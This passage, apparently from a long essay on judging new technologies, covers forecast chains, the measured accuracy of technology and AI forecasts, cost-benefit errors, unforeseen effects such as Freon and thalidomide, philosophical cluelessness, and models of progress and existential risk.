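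Requiring every measure to favour the same product gives fewer verdicts as the list of measures grows. If two products are equally likely to win on each of ten unrelated measures, the chance that one of them wins on all ten is 1 in 512. People can keep the list short by leaving out unreasonable measures, but deciding which those are is another value judgement, which an interested party could exploit. A manufacturer who fears an unfavourable verdict could block it by adding one measure on which its own product wins. Even when one product wins on every measure, it may have a harmful effect that none of them covers, as Freon did on the ozone layer.

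When the measures disagree and there is no verdict, a technology that needs a permit stays off the market, while one that is already available, such as TikTok, remains available.

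## Forecasting what a technology will do

Before a technology launches, an official who has chosen a measure of benefit cannot apply it until someone forecasts the technology's effects. This takes several forecasts, each based on the one before.

### The chain of forecasts

Forecasting what a technology will do takes four steps: predicting what it will be able to do, who will adopt it, what they will use it for, and how that will affect everyone else. In 1930 Midgley's colleagues could forecast Freon's capabilities and adopters quite well. They knew that it would cool a cabinet without poisoning anyone, and that refrigerator makers badly wanted such a fluid. They would have had more trouble forecasting its uses, because spray cans came later, and forecasting its effects on everyone else required chemistry that nobody had yet worked out.

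Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident in each link of a chain, and the links are independent. Confidence in the whole chain falls to 49% after two links, 34% after three and 24% after four. Even with 90% confidence in each link, it falls to 66% after four.

The links are seldom independent, however. The general rule is

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A, B and C)

where P(B | A) is the chance of B given that A has happened. Imagine a device that is equally likely to turn out cheap or expensive to make. If it is cheap, each link has a 90% chance of holding, and if it is expensive, each has a 50% chance. Any single link still has a 70% chance, but the whole chain now has a 36% chance instead of 24%, because a low price helps at every stage. If the first three links hold, the device is probably cheap, and the chance of the fourth rises to 84%. Dependence can also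 work the other way. When farmers adopt a pesticide very widely, insects become resistant to it sooner, so success at the second link makes the hoped-for harvests less likely.

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses an election forecast to show how splitting an event into stages can mislead forecasters. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about a 2% chance of winning. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%. Yudkowsky thinks Silver judged the later stages by what he believed at the start, without considering how his view of Trump would change if Trump passed the early ones. He adds that people forget alternative routes to an outcome and tend to choose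 middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities was conditional on the earlier stages, and that he had considered other routes and found them much less likely. He is right that the multiplication itself is valid. But when estimating the fourth stage, it is hard to imagine that the first three have each surprised you by succeeding, and to adjust the estimate accordingly.

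Alternative routes matter especially for harms, since a low probability for one route is a weak reason to dismiss a harm that could also arise by another. CFCs, for example, could reach the stratosphere from spray cans, leaking refrigerators or foam. If a harm has two independent routes with a 24% chance each, the chance that at least one leads to it is 42%.

Whether people adopt a technology and how they use it depend heavily on their habits. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, lists features that help an innovation spread, such as a clear advantage over what it replaces and the chance to try it first. Researchers who study everyday habits usually expect adoption to be slower than a simple comparison of products suggests. Someone who buys an electric car has to learn to plan around its range, and may miss the image they projected by driving a pickup truck with a big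 engine. A forecast that is right about adoption can still be wrong about use. If a more efficient machine makes something cheaper, people may buy more of it and use up part of the expected savings.

### Forecasting methods

Trend extrapolation extends a past series of figures into the future. It works best for capability and cost, which people can measure year after year. The forecaster still has to choose the shape of the curve. A test score that rises from 2% to 4% in a year will reach 6% the next year if it gains two points a year, but 8% if it doubles every year. A completely new technology has no past series, and a trend in performance does not indicate how people will use the product.

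More data does not necessarily improve a forecast. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) compares two models that estimate the chance of a technical advance in a given year. One uses four facts about past advances, and the other adds twenty indicators of the products on the market. Each model made 2,393 predictions over 19 test years, from 2005 to 2023. In most years the larger model was worse at ranking which advances were likely, and its more confident predictions were overconfident.

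Expert panels can consider any step between a technology and its effects, even steps for which there are no data. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. This reduces the influence of the most forceful experts, but it cannot correct a mistake that the whole profession shares. For example, a panel of chemists in 1960 would probably have agreed that CFCs were harmless.

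A *reference class* is a set of similar past cases. If past railways cost 45% more than planned on average, a planner with an estimate of $1 billion should expect to pay about $1.45 billion, even without knowing what will go wrong. Using a reference class corrects for optimism, but the forecaster has to decide which cases are similar. A chatbot could belong with search engines, pocket calculators or human assistants, and each class would lead to a different forecast.

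Scenarios are detailed stories about possible futures. They can describe uses, social effects and changes in what people value, which the other methods rarely cover. They help people prepare for several outcomes, but they usually come without probabilities. Each added detail can make a story more convincing, but it also makes the story less likely, because one more thing has to come true.

### How often technology forecasts come true

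*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is the largest comparison of these methods. Mullins's team took 761 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more from 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, and could check 435. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 succeeded, or 35%.

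| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The ranking is uncertain because it depends heavily on two documents. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Half of the successes for quantitative trends came from a single NASA document, and without it that method's success rate drops to about 37%, no better than that of models. Mullins found that every method beat uninformed guessing, and that forecasts more than 20 years ahead did no worse than forecasts 10 years ahead.

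Other studies have found much higher and much lower rates. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each prediction they felt able to judge on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti contrast this with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded.

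Much of that gap comes from how the studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues used the same 30% window as Mullins, so a technology that arrived much earlier than predicted counted as a failure. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as entirely true if a tested system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if it had appeared in 1999. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". Their test suits an army that wants to know what it may face, but it shows little about whether people can predict when a technology will arrive.

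Accuracy also varies with the subject of the forecast. Kott and Perconti's experts gave an average score of 0.87 to predictions about sensing, communications and other information technology, but only 0.65 to those about weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found the same pattern in 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. A panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright suggests that computing already had steady trends in cost and performance by 1967, which forecasters could extend.

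A hit rate also has to be compared with what chance would produce. Kott and Perconti cite a study of 18 possible developments in mental health care. In 1981, forecasters expected nine of them to happen and nine not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 forecasts (72%) had proved right, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. A method with a low hit rate can still be useful. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a method by Khanbayov and Kurban for spotting research topics that are about to take off. Only 27% of the topics it picked took off, but that was twice the rate among all topics, and its picks included 63% of the topics that took off.

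None of these hit rates accounts for developments that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study and of the field, since an army can suffer as much from a weapon nobody predicted as from a predicted weapon that never arrived.

### Recent forecasts about AI

Forecasts about artificial intelligence could be tested unusually quickly, because many people made numerical predictions and the results came in within a few years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic.

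| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
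| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a problem in the class of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in the field, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

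He gives two reasons for his errors, both of them mistakes about how to extend a trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he put many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also failed to appreciate that on some tests a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

These forecasters did worst on capability, the first link in the chain, and better on adoption. Most of them also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet. That was a safe prediction because large economies rarely change much in 18 months, so it doesn't show that social effects are easier to forecast than capability. It is harder to predict when the change will come and who will gain from it.

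Some forecasts about AI were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a very rapid takeoff. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as it predicted, and they later raised this to about 75%. But even this scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. It had settled five of them by August, and only one had come true. Five is too few to estimate a success rate, and people who make the loudest predictions are not typical forecasters.

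A general rule such as "expect things to go faster than you think" would not have helped either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 169 experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, but AI did reach that standard. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

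Across the 38 questions with known answers, the individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the rule. The Institute notes that many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favours simple rules.

### Forecasts of social effects

Most of these studies tested whether a technology would exist, how well it would perform or how many people would use it. A ministry needs to know what it will do to people's lives, and researchers have scored far fewer such forecasts. The clearest evidence comes from an old study, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), which compared Americans' predictions with what happened later and separated predictions of technical change from predictions of its effects. Fewer than half of all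 predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so, and those about effects were significantly less accurate. Expertise in the particular technology made no difference to accuracy.

H. G. Wells did better, according to Paul Crabtree, a retired government analyst. The Wilson Quarterly reports that Crabtree checked dozens of predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) and judged about 80% at least partly right. Several were about society, including that marriage would decline and that technology would leave a poorly educated underclass without work. Wells also expected 40 million people to live in and around New York, about twice the actual number. A single judge who gives credit for partly right answers will usually find many of them, and Wells is famous partly because his guesses turned out well.

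Even a fair judge would find it hard to score a forecast of a technology's social effects, because the judge must estimate what would have happened without the technology. Marriage did decline, but Wells correctly predicted an effect of technology only if it declined more than it would have without the new machines. Nobody can observe that baseline, a problem that does not arise when the forecast is about a tank or a test score. Kott and Perconti recommend scoring whether a technology is ready, not its impact or how widely people adopt it, because readiness is easier to judge and does not depend on market conditions. That is sensible advice for measuring forecasters' skill, but it leaves forecasts of social effects almost untested. No one appears to have repeated Wise's comparison on a large set of modern forecasts.

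### Predicted and observed costs and benefits

Governments have long records for one part of the problem, because they write down what a project should cost and how many people should use it. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, compared such estimates with results for 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, including railways, dams and power plants. The projects date from 1927 to 2018, according to Oxford's Saïd Business School. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that planners typically overestimate the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project. At those rates, a project with a predicted ratio of 2 would have an actual ratio between 0.7 and 1.3, so its benefits might or might not exceed its costs.

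The errors mostly go in one direction. In an earlier study of 258 transport projects (2002), Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl found that railways cost an average of 45% more than forecast and roads 20% more. If planners were merely uncertain, they would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them. Some planners are probably too optimistic, and others may give low figures on purpose to get their projects approved.

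These comparisons show less about value than their titles suggest. They count construction costs and usually measure benefits by demand in the first year, such as the number of passengers. They leave out pollution, later running costs and gradual growth in use. A railway that costs more and carries fewer people than planned may still do more good than harm if the forecast benefits were large enough.

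Cost forecasts for regulations, unlike those for railways, tend to be too high. In 2000, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of only three. One reason was that firms found cheaper ways to comply than expected. Another was that the rules often achieved less than planned, for example because some firms did not comply, which suggests that regulators had overestimated the benefits too. An official deciding whether to restrict a technology may therefore need to lower the forecast cost of the rule, while one deciding whether to fund a railway should raise the forecast.

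### Unexpected harms

An unintended effect can still be expected. In Andrews's example, a doctor who prescribes a painkiller doesn't want it to make the patient drowsy, but expects that it will and warns the patient not to drive. The effects that ruin forecasts are the ones nobody expected, and they can arise at any link, even when the technology works as its designers intended.

Andrews mentions a hospital that introduced a computer system for ordering drugs and tests to reduce medical errors, after which deaths rose. The best-known case of this kind is at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which installed such a system in 2002. Yong Han and colleagues reported in 2005 that among children transferred there for specialised care, 39 of 1,394 (2.8%) died in the 13 months before the change and 36 of 548 (6.6%) died in the five months after it. Staff had been able to order drugs while the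 ambulance was still on its way, but the new system did not accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. An order that had taken seconds by hand now took a minute or two, and doctors and nurses spent more time at computers and less at the bedside.

Han and colleagues compared the same hospital before and after it installed the system, so other changes may have contributed to the increase in deaths. A children's hospital in Seattle later installed the same system and found no increase. If the software did cause the deaths in Pittsburgh, the failure was at the third link, in how people had to use it on a busy ward. Testing whether the software caught wrong doses would not have revealed this, but rehearsing its use with an emergency patient might have.

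### Unexpected benefits

Thalidomide, which Andrews includes among four well-known technological disasters, also had unexpected benefits. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and the company withdrew it in 1961. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave some of the remaining drug as a sedative to leprosy patients who were in too much pain to sleep. Within days their skin inflammation began to clear up. American regulators approved thalidomide for this condition in 1998, with strict rules to prevent its use in pregnancy. A year later researchers reported that it had helped about a third of 84 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, most of whom had already relapsed after intensive treatment.

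Forecasters can't ignore unexpected benefits and harms, because there is no good reason to assume that the two roughly cancel out. People who discover a new use for a product have a reason to repeat it and tell others, so benefits to users tend to spread. Harm to people who don't use the product gives its users no such reason to stop, and it may go unnoticed for decades, as the damage from CFCs did.

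The record of past surprises cannot show how often harmful and beneficial ones occur, because missed benefits are harder to notice than harms. Victims of a harm can complain or go to court, and historians can later study the documents. But if Sheskin had found no thalidomide left to try, his patients would never have known what they had missed. This matters for precaution because a complete ban prevents both harms and the discovery of benefits.

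## Effects too distant to forecast

The technology forecasts that researchers have scored for accuracy look only a few decades ahead. A technology can have effects for as long as there are people, so most of its effects may come too late for anyone to forecast. These distant effects could together outweigh everything in a cost-benefit analysis, and nobody knows whether they will be good or bad.

### Lenman's argument

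The philosopher James Lenman built an argument on this problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Like Thomson, he was arguing against consequentialism. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out the argument in nine steps, which reduce to five:

1. Many acts, including trivial ones, change who will be born, and the effects of this spread through history in ways that nobody can trace.
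2. The effects that people can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the whole.
3. If consequentialism is true, whether an act is right depends on the whole.
4. So if consequentialism is true, nobody can tell whether such an act is right. This includes Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust, which also changed who was born.
5. But everybody can tell that this decision was wrong, so consequentialism is false.

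Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), shows how a small act can change who is born with the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them are in slightly different places than they would have been, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are almost certain to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, whose actions over a lifetime change which other children are born. Putting refrigerators in a million kitchens must have the same kind of effect on a much larger scale.

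The difficulty of forecasting distant effects remains even for people who reject consequentialism, because consequences carry some weight in any plausible moral theory. A ministry that wants to know whether a technology is good overall therefore needs to know about its distant effects too.

### Why unforeseeable effects can cancel

Greaves agrees that nobody can know which of two acts will actually turn out better. She rejects the view, defended by the philosopher J. J. C. Smart in 1973, that an act's effects die away like ripples on a pond. If helping an old lady leads to a different child being born, that child's whole life is an effect of the help, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

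The actual effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so it will be about 100, positive or negative, which is far larger than a foreseeable benefit of 5.

But the sum is as likely to be +100 as −100, so the act's *expected value*, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities, is still 5. Leaving the old lady at the kerb is as likely to lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century as helping her is. Greaves concludes that people who choose by expected value can ignore effects of this kind.

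Lenman had objected that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which requires people to give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. Someone who knows only that a book's cover has a single colour could give red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or one tenth, by counting ten possible colours. Greaves replies that only an unrestricted principle has this defect. Medical statisticians rely on something similar when they start a trial with no prior view about whether a drug works, and few people want to give up medical trials. She admits that nobody has yet said exactly which restricted principle is correct.

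Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, sees a deeper problem. Suppose the helper had gone to the pub instead. Hájek thinks there is no fact about which ticket would then have won the next lottery, because any ticket might have won. He also thinks there is no fact about which children people would have had, or whether the world would have been better. If he is right, a technology has no definite long-run baseline, because no single history would have followed without it. This is another reason to compare probabilities. Hájek imagines a psychopath who might connect a doomsday device to a coin toss. Nobody can truly say that billions would die if he did, but the one-in-two chance is enough to condemn the act.

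### Systematic reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the cases above *simple* cluelessness. In *complex* cluelessness, people have some reason to think that one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better than another's, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a simple technology, the insecticide-treated bednet. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it prevents young children from dying of malaria. Saving these children also changes the size of the population, both because they may have children themselves and because parents tend to have fewer children when more survive. If the population grows, some people will argue that the world is already too crowded and others that it needs more people. Outside funding for health services may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. These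 effects could be larger than the direct benefit, and unlike the stories about the dictator, they do not come in matching pairs.

Major technologies nearly always give us reasons to expect both good and bad distant effects. Nuclear fission can supply electricity with little carbon dioxide, which is a reason to expect a richer and cooler world, but it also helps more countries make bombs. These two considerations are hard to compare, but that doesn't mean they balance.

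Some invented figures show what this does to a decision. Suppose a technology has a foreseeable benefit of 10 and a long-run effect of either +100 or −100. If the probability of the good effect is p, the expected value is

10 + 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 90

The expected value is 10 at p = 50%, as in the simple case. But if the evidence supports any probability from 40% to 60%, the expected value could range from −10 to +30.

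Greaves considers several rules for choosing when a range of probabilities is reasonable. A liberal rule allows any option unless another is better at every probability in the range, so the ministry could either approve or reject this technology. A restrictive rule allows an option only if no other is better at any probability in the range, which would forbid both. The ministry could also settle on one probability, which Greaves concedes may be the right response. But then an official who chooses 46% will approve the technology and one who chooses 44% will reject it, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

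*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. The boundary may well be blurred, but people can say a good deal about whether a reactor's effects might tend to be good or bad, and nothing about the effects of helping the old lady across the road.

The MIT notes argue that saving a life does not become less important because other lives are also at stake, so the benefits a ministry can see keep their full weight. This is reassuring when the ministry has no reason to expect the unseen effects to be either good or bad, but less so when it has specific reasons to fear them.

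### Moving all progress forward by a year

In the long run, technology affects how long humanity lasts. Philosopher Toby Ord's essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) shows that the usual case for faster progress depends on this effect.

Ord imagines a burst of progress that permanently puts everything, including science, the economy and moral norms, a year ahead of schedule. Since life has tended to improve, people in every later year would be better off than they would have been. But humanity will end one day, and whether the progress is good overall depends on whether the end also comes a year earlier. Progress would not change the date of an asteroid impact, but if a future invention is going to destroy humanity soon after its discovery, progress would bring that forward too.

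Let q(t) be the quality of life at time t, and let humanity end at time T. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve from 0 to T. Let F be the value of the first year, from 0 to 1, and let L be the value of the year from T to T + 1, which humanity would not otherwise have reached. Moving everything a year earlier then has one of two results:

- If T is fixed, people skip the first year and gain an extra one at the end, so the value changes by L − F.
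- If the end moves too, people skip the first year and gain nothing to replace it, so the value changes by −F.

Ord compares speeding up progress, when doing so also brings humanity's end forward, to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

Suppose that q = 1 + 0.02t and T = 100. The first year is worth 1.01 and the extra last year 3.01. Advancing progress therefore gains 2.00 if the end is fixed and loses 1.01 if it moves. If the probability of a moving end is p, the expected gain is zero when

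(1 − p)(L − F) = pF, which gives p = 1 − F/L

In this illustration, advancing progress is worthwhile only if the probability of a moving end is below about 66%. Nobody knows the true curve or the true date, but the better the last year is compared with the first, the higher this threshold. If the last year were ten times as good, the threshold would be 90%. Ord finds this a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

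He argues that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives without showing whether it also shortens humanity's future. He does not conclude that progress is bad.

### Objections to Ord's argument

Nobody can jump a year ahead. People have to live through the faster progress, and that time has value too. Counting it barely changes the result. Suppose progress runs at double speed for one year and then returns to normal. People live through two years' improvements in one, and the gain and the loss each change by only 0.01. A permanent increase in speed makes more difference:

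| Change to the example | Fixed end | Moving end | Break-even probability of a moving end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump ahead by a year | +2.00 | −1.01 | 66% |
| Double speed for one year | +1.99 | −1.02 | 66% |
| 1% faster forever | +1.00 | −1.98 | 34% |

If faster progress brings the end forward, a permanent speed-up shortens the time people spend at every level of quality, including the best ones. It could be good overall only if the period of rapid change were valuable for some other reason, such as the excitement of discovery.

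The argument also assumes that the skipped year is good. Some people believe that the suffering caused by factory farming outweighs all the good in human lives. If they are right, the present year has negative value and skipping it is a gain even if the end comes sooner, though few defenders of progress would want to rely on this.

Discounting later years is another way to avoid the conclusion. In the example, a discount rate above about 0.8% a year makes the advance worthwhile even if it brings the end forward by a year, because the lost year is so far away. Ord replies that the case for progress would then rest on impatience, and calls this "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

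*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a direct reply to Ord, argues that people should act as if civilisation has a fixed end. A civilisation that lasts until some outside event ends it has probably spread widely and governed itself well, so worlds with a fixed end contain most of the value. But an advance doesn't necessarily add more value to a more valuable world. Suppose quality of life levels off at 3 after a century and stays there for a million years. The future is then worth about three million, but an extra year at the end is worth only 3, so the advance gains about 2, as before. The paper also includes a counterexample to its own case. If worlds with a moving end are 15 times as likely and those with a fixed end are only 10 times as valuable, its method favours slowing down.

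Ord's argument does not support stopping progress altogether. In the example, a century without progress is worth 100 and a century with it is worth 200. Progress would still be the better choice even if it caused humanity to end after 62 years. The comparison would change if stopping progress made humanity last much longer, but humanity may not last long without progress either, because it would still have the dangerous technologies that already exist.

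### Whether faster growth lowers the risk

Ord's two cases leave out the possibility that progress delays human extinction. He doubts that protection from natural disasters could delay it much, because the natural risk of extinction is so low (below 1 in 870,000 a year, by one estimate). But progress might also reduce the risks that people create.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They distinguish two kinds, which faster progress affects differently: *state risk*, which comes from having a dangerous technology, and *transition risk*, which comes from developing a new one.

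With state risk, people are in danger for as long as they remain at a dangerous level of technology. If this lasts 100 years at a risk of 0.2% a year, and the world is safe afterwards, the chance of survival is about 82%. If progress is twice as fast, the danger lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 90%. If the world never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain no matter how fast progress is.

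With transition risk, each new step is dangerous in itself. If humanity takes ten steps with a 2% risk each, its chance of survival is about 82%. Going faster doesn't change this unless haste makes each step riskier. If the risk rises to 3% per step, the chance of survival falls to 74%. Stopping before the first step would avoid this risk altogether.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the danger to pass. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Risk could then rise and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality. In a simulation with a present risk of about 0.1% a year, the risk begins to fall around the middle of this century and humanity's chance of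 long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten years that each carry a risk of slightly more than 0.1%.

The simulation assumes the present level of risk rather than measuring it, and assumes that governments spend the right amount on safety for their level of wealth. If safety measures do not keep up, faster progress can be disastrous. In one of the paper's examples, safety measures divide the yearly risk by (1 + t)² on a fixed timetable, while technology multiplies it by (1 + t)ᵏ. With k = 0.5, the yearly risks add up to 2 over all time, and the chance of survival is e⁻², or about 14%. With k = 1.5, they add up to infinity, and the chance of survival is zero.

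According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model made consumption the source of existential risk, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. The 2024 version makes risk depend directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection. This change does not address the worry about governments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that spending on existential safety is far too low, even for governments that discount the future at ordinary rates.

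In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Their reasoning, quoted in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, is that growth shortens the time people spend exposed to existing dangers, but if running more experiments at once makes each one more dangerous, too much growth raises the total risk. In that case, the safest rate lies between the slowest and the fastest, and below it, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

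This model measures the chance of eventual catastrophe, while Ord's argument also counts the time people have before it. If progress brings a series of dangerous steps forward by a year without making any of them riskier, the chance of catastrophe stays the same, but any catastrophe comes a year sooner, so on Ord's account people still lose a year. With state risk, skipping a year also means skipping that year's danger. If that danger is 0.1% a year, skipping it raises the expected value of everything that follows by about 0.1%. This makes up for the lost year if the future is worth more than about a thousand years like the present one.

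### Weighing benefits against the risk of extinction

*AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, describes economist Chad Jones's model of the trade-off between faster growth from artificial intelligence and the chance that it destroys humanity. Jones finds that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about pushing AI forward for economic gain alone, and that even infinite wealth might not justify the danger. The reason, again, is that extra money improves people's lives less as they get richer. If life is now worth 6 on some scale and no amount of money could raise it above 7, even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, since longer lives directly offset the risk of death.

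In 2023, the economist Matt Clancy compared the benefits and dangers of science as a whole. He estimated the benefits to health and income from past trends. For the danger, he used forecasts of engineered pandemics by the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who also underestimated progress in AI. The returns to science were strongly positive if he left out the risk of a pandemic ending civilisation. Once he included that risk, the answer depended on how much weight he gave the distant future and on whose forecasts he used, because the two groups disagreed widely about how likely such a pandemic was.

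### Changing the order of technologies

Governments usually choose which projects to fund and which to restrict, rather than whether to speed up all progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that they use these choices to change the order in which technologies arrive, a strategy he called *differential technological development*. They would delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers.

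Suppose that a method for making dangerous viruses will arrive in year 15 and a fast way to make vaccines in year 20, and that each year between them carries a 1% risk of disaster. Bringing both forward by three years leaves the gap at five years and the risk at about 5%. Bringing only the vaccine method forward cuts the gap to two years and the risk to about 2%. A ministry can see that the second plan is better without knowing whether progress as a whole is good. The distant effects of a richer and more advanced world matter to this choice only if they would differ between the two plans.

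Ord points out that if advancing everything together is harmful but advancing some parts is helpful, advancing the remaining parts must be more harmful than advancing the whole. This is awkward for people who defend progress in general, and he thinks it might be a reason to favour moral and institutional progress and even to delay some science and technology.

A ministry cannot use a ranking to decide how much to spend on research in total, or whether to fund even the better of two projects. To make the ranking, it also has to know which technologies create danger, which protect against it, and how progress in one affects the others, and this may be hard to find out. In the example, if the research that brings the vaccine method forward by three years also brings the dangerous viruses forward by four, the gap grows from five years to six. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*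 notes that early nuclear physicists might have guessed that their work would lead to large explosives, but learned only later that it would lead to weapons that could destroy cities.

The ministry also needs to know whether a delay will last. If it stops funding a dangerous project and a laboratory abroad finishes the work just as soon, the ministry has gained no time and may have lost the chance to set safety rules. It also has to estimate how long the protective technology will take to reach people, since a vaccine method does little good until factories can use it.

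Freon shows how easily a ranking can go wrong. In 1930, anyone who sorted refrigerants into dangerous and protective ones would have called ammonia dangerous and Freon protective. Better instruments for measuring air would have been a safer choice, because they can reveal dangers that nobody has predicted. Lovelock traced CFCs with a detector that dated from the late 1950s and that other scientists had already used to find pesticide residues.

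## When a technology changes the standards it is judged by

Even someone who could forecast a technology's effects perfectly would need a standard to judge them by, and some technologies change that standard. A change that a technology causes in moral beliefs or practices is called *techno-moral change*. The usual example is the contraceptive pill. An official in 1960 could have foreseen every birth the pill would prevent and still reached a verdict that most people in the same country would reject twenty years later.

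### The contraceptive pill

American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960, and the pill reached the Netherlands around 1963. *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) describes Dutch sexual morality before the pill. Sex belonged in marriage and was for having children, abortion was a crime, and the law did not recognise marital rape. Over the next few decades, most Dutch people came to accept sex before marriage and sex for pleasure, couples began to plan their children, and marital rape became a crime.

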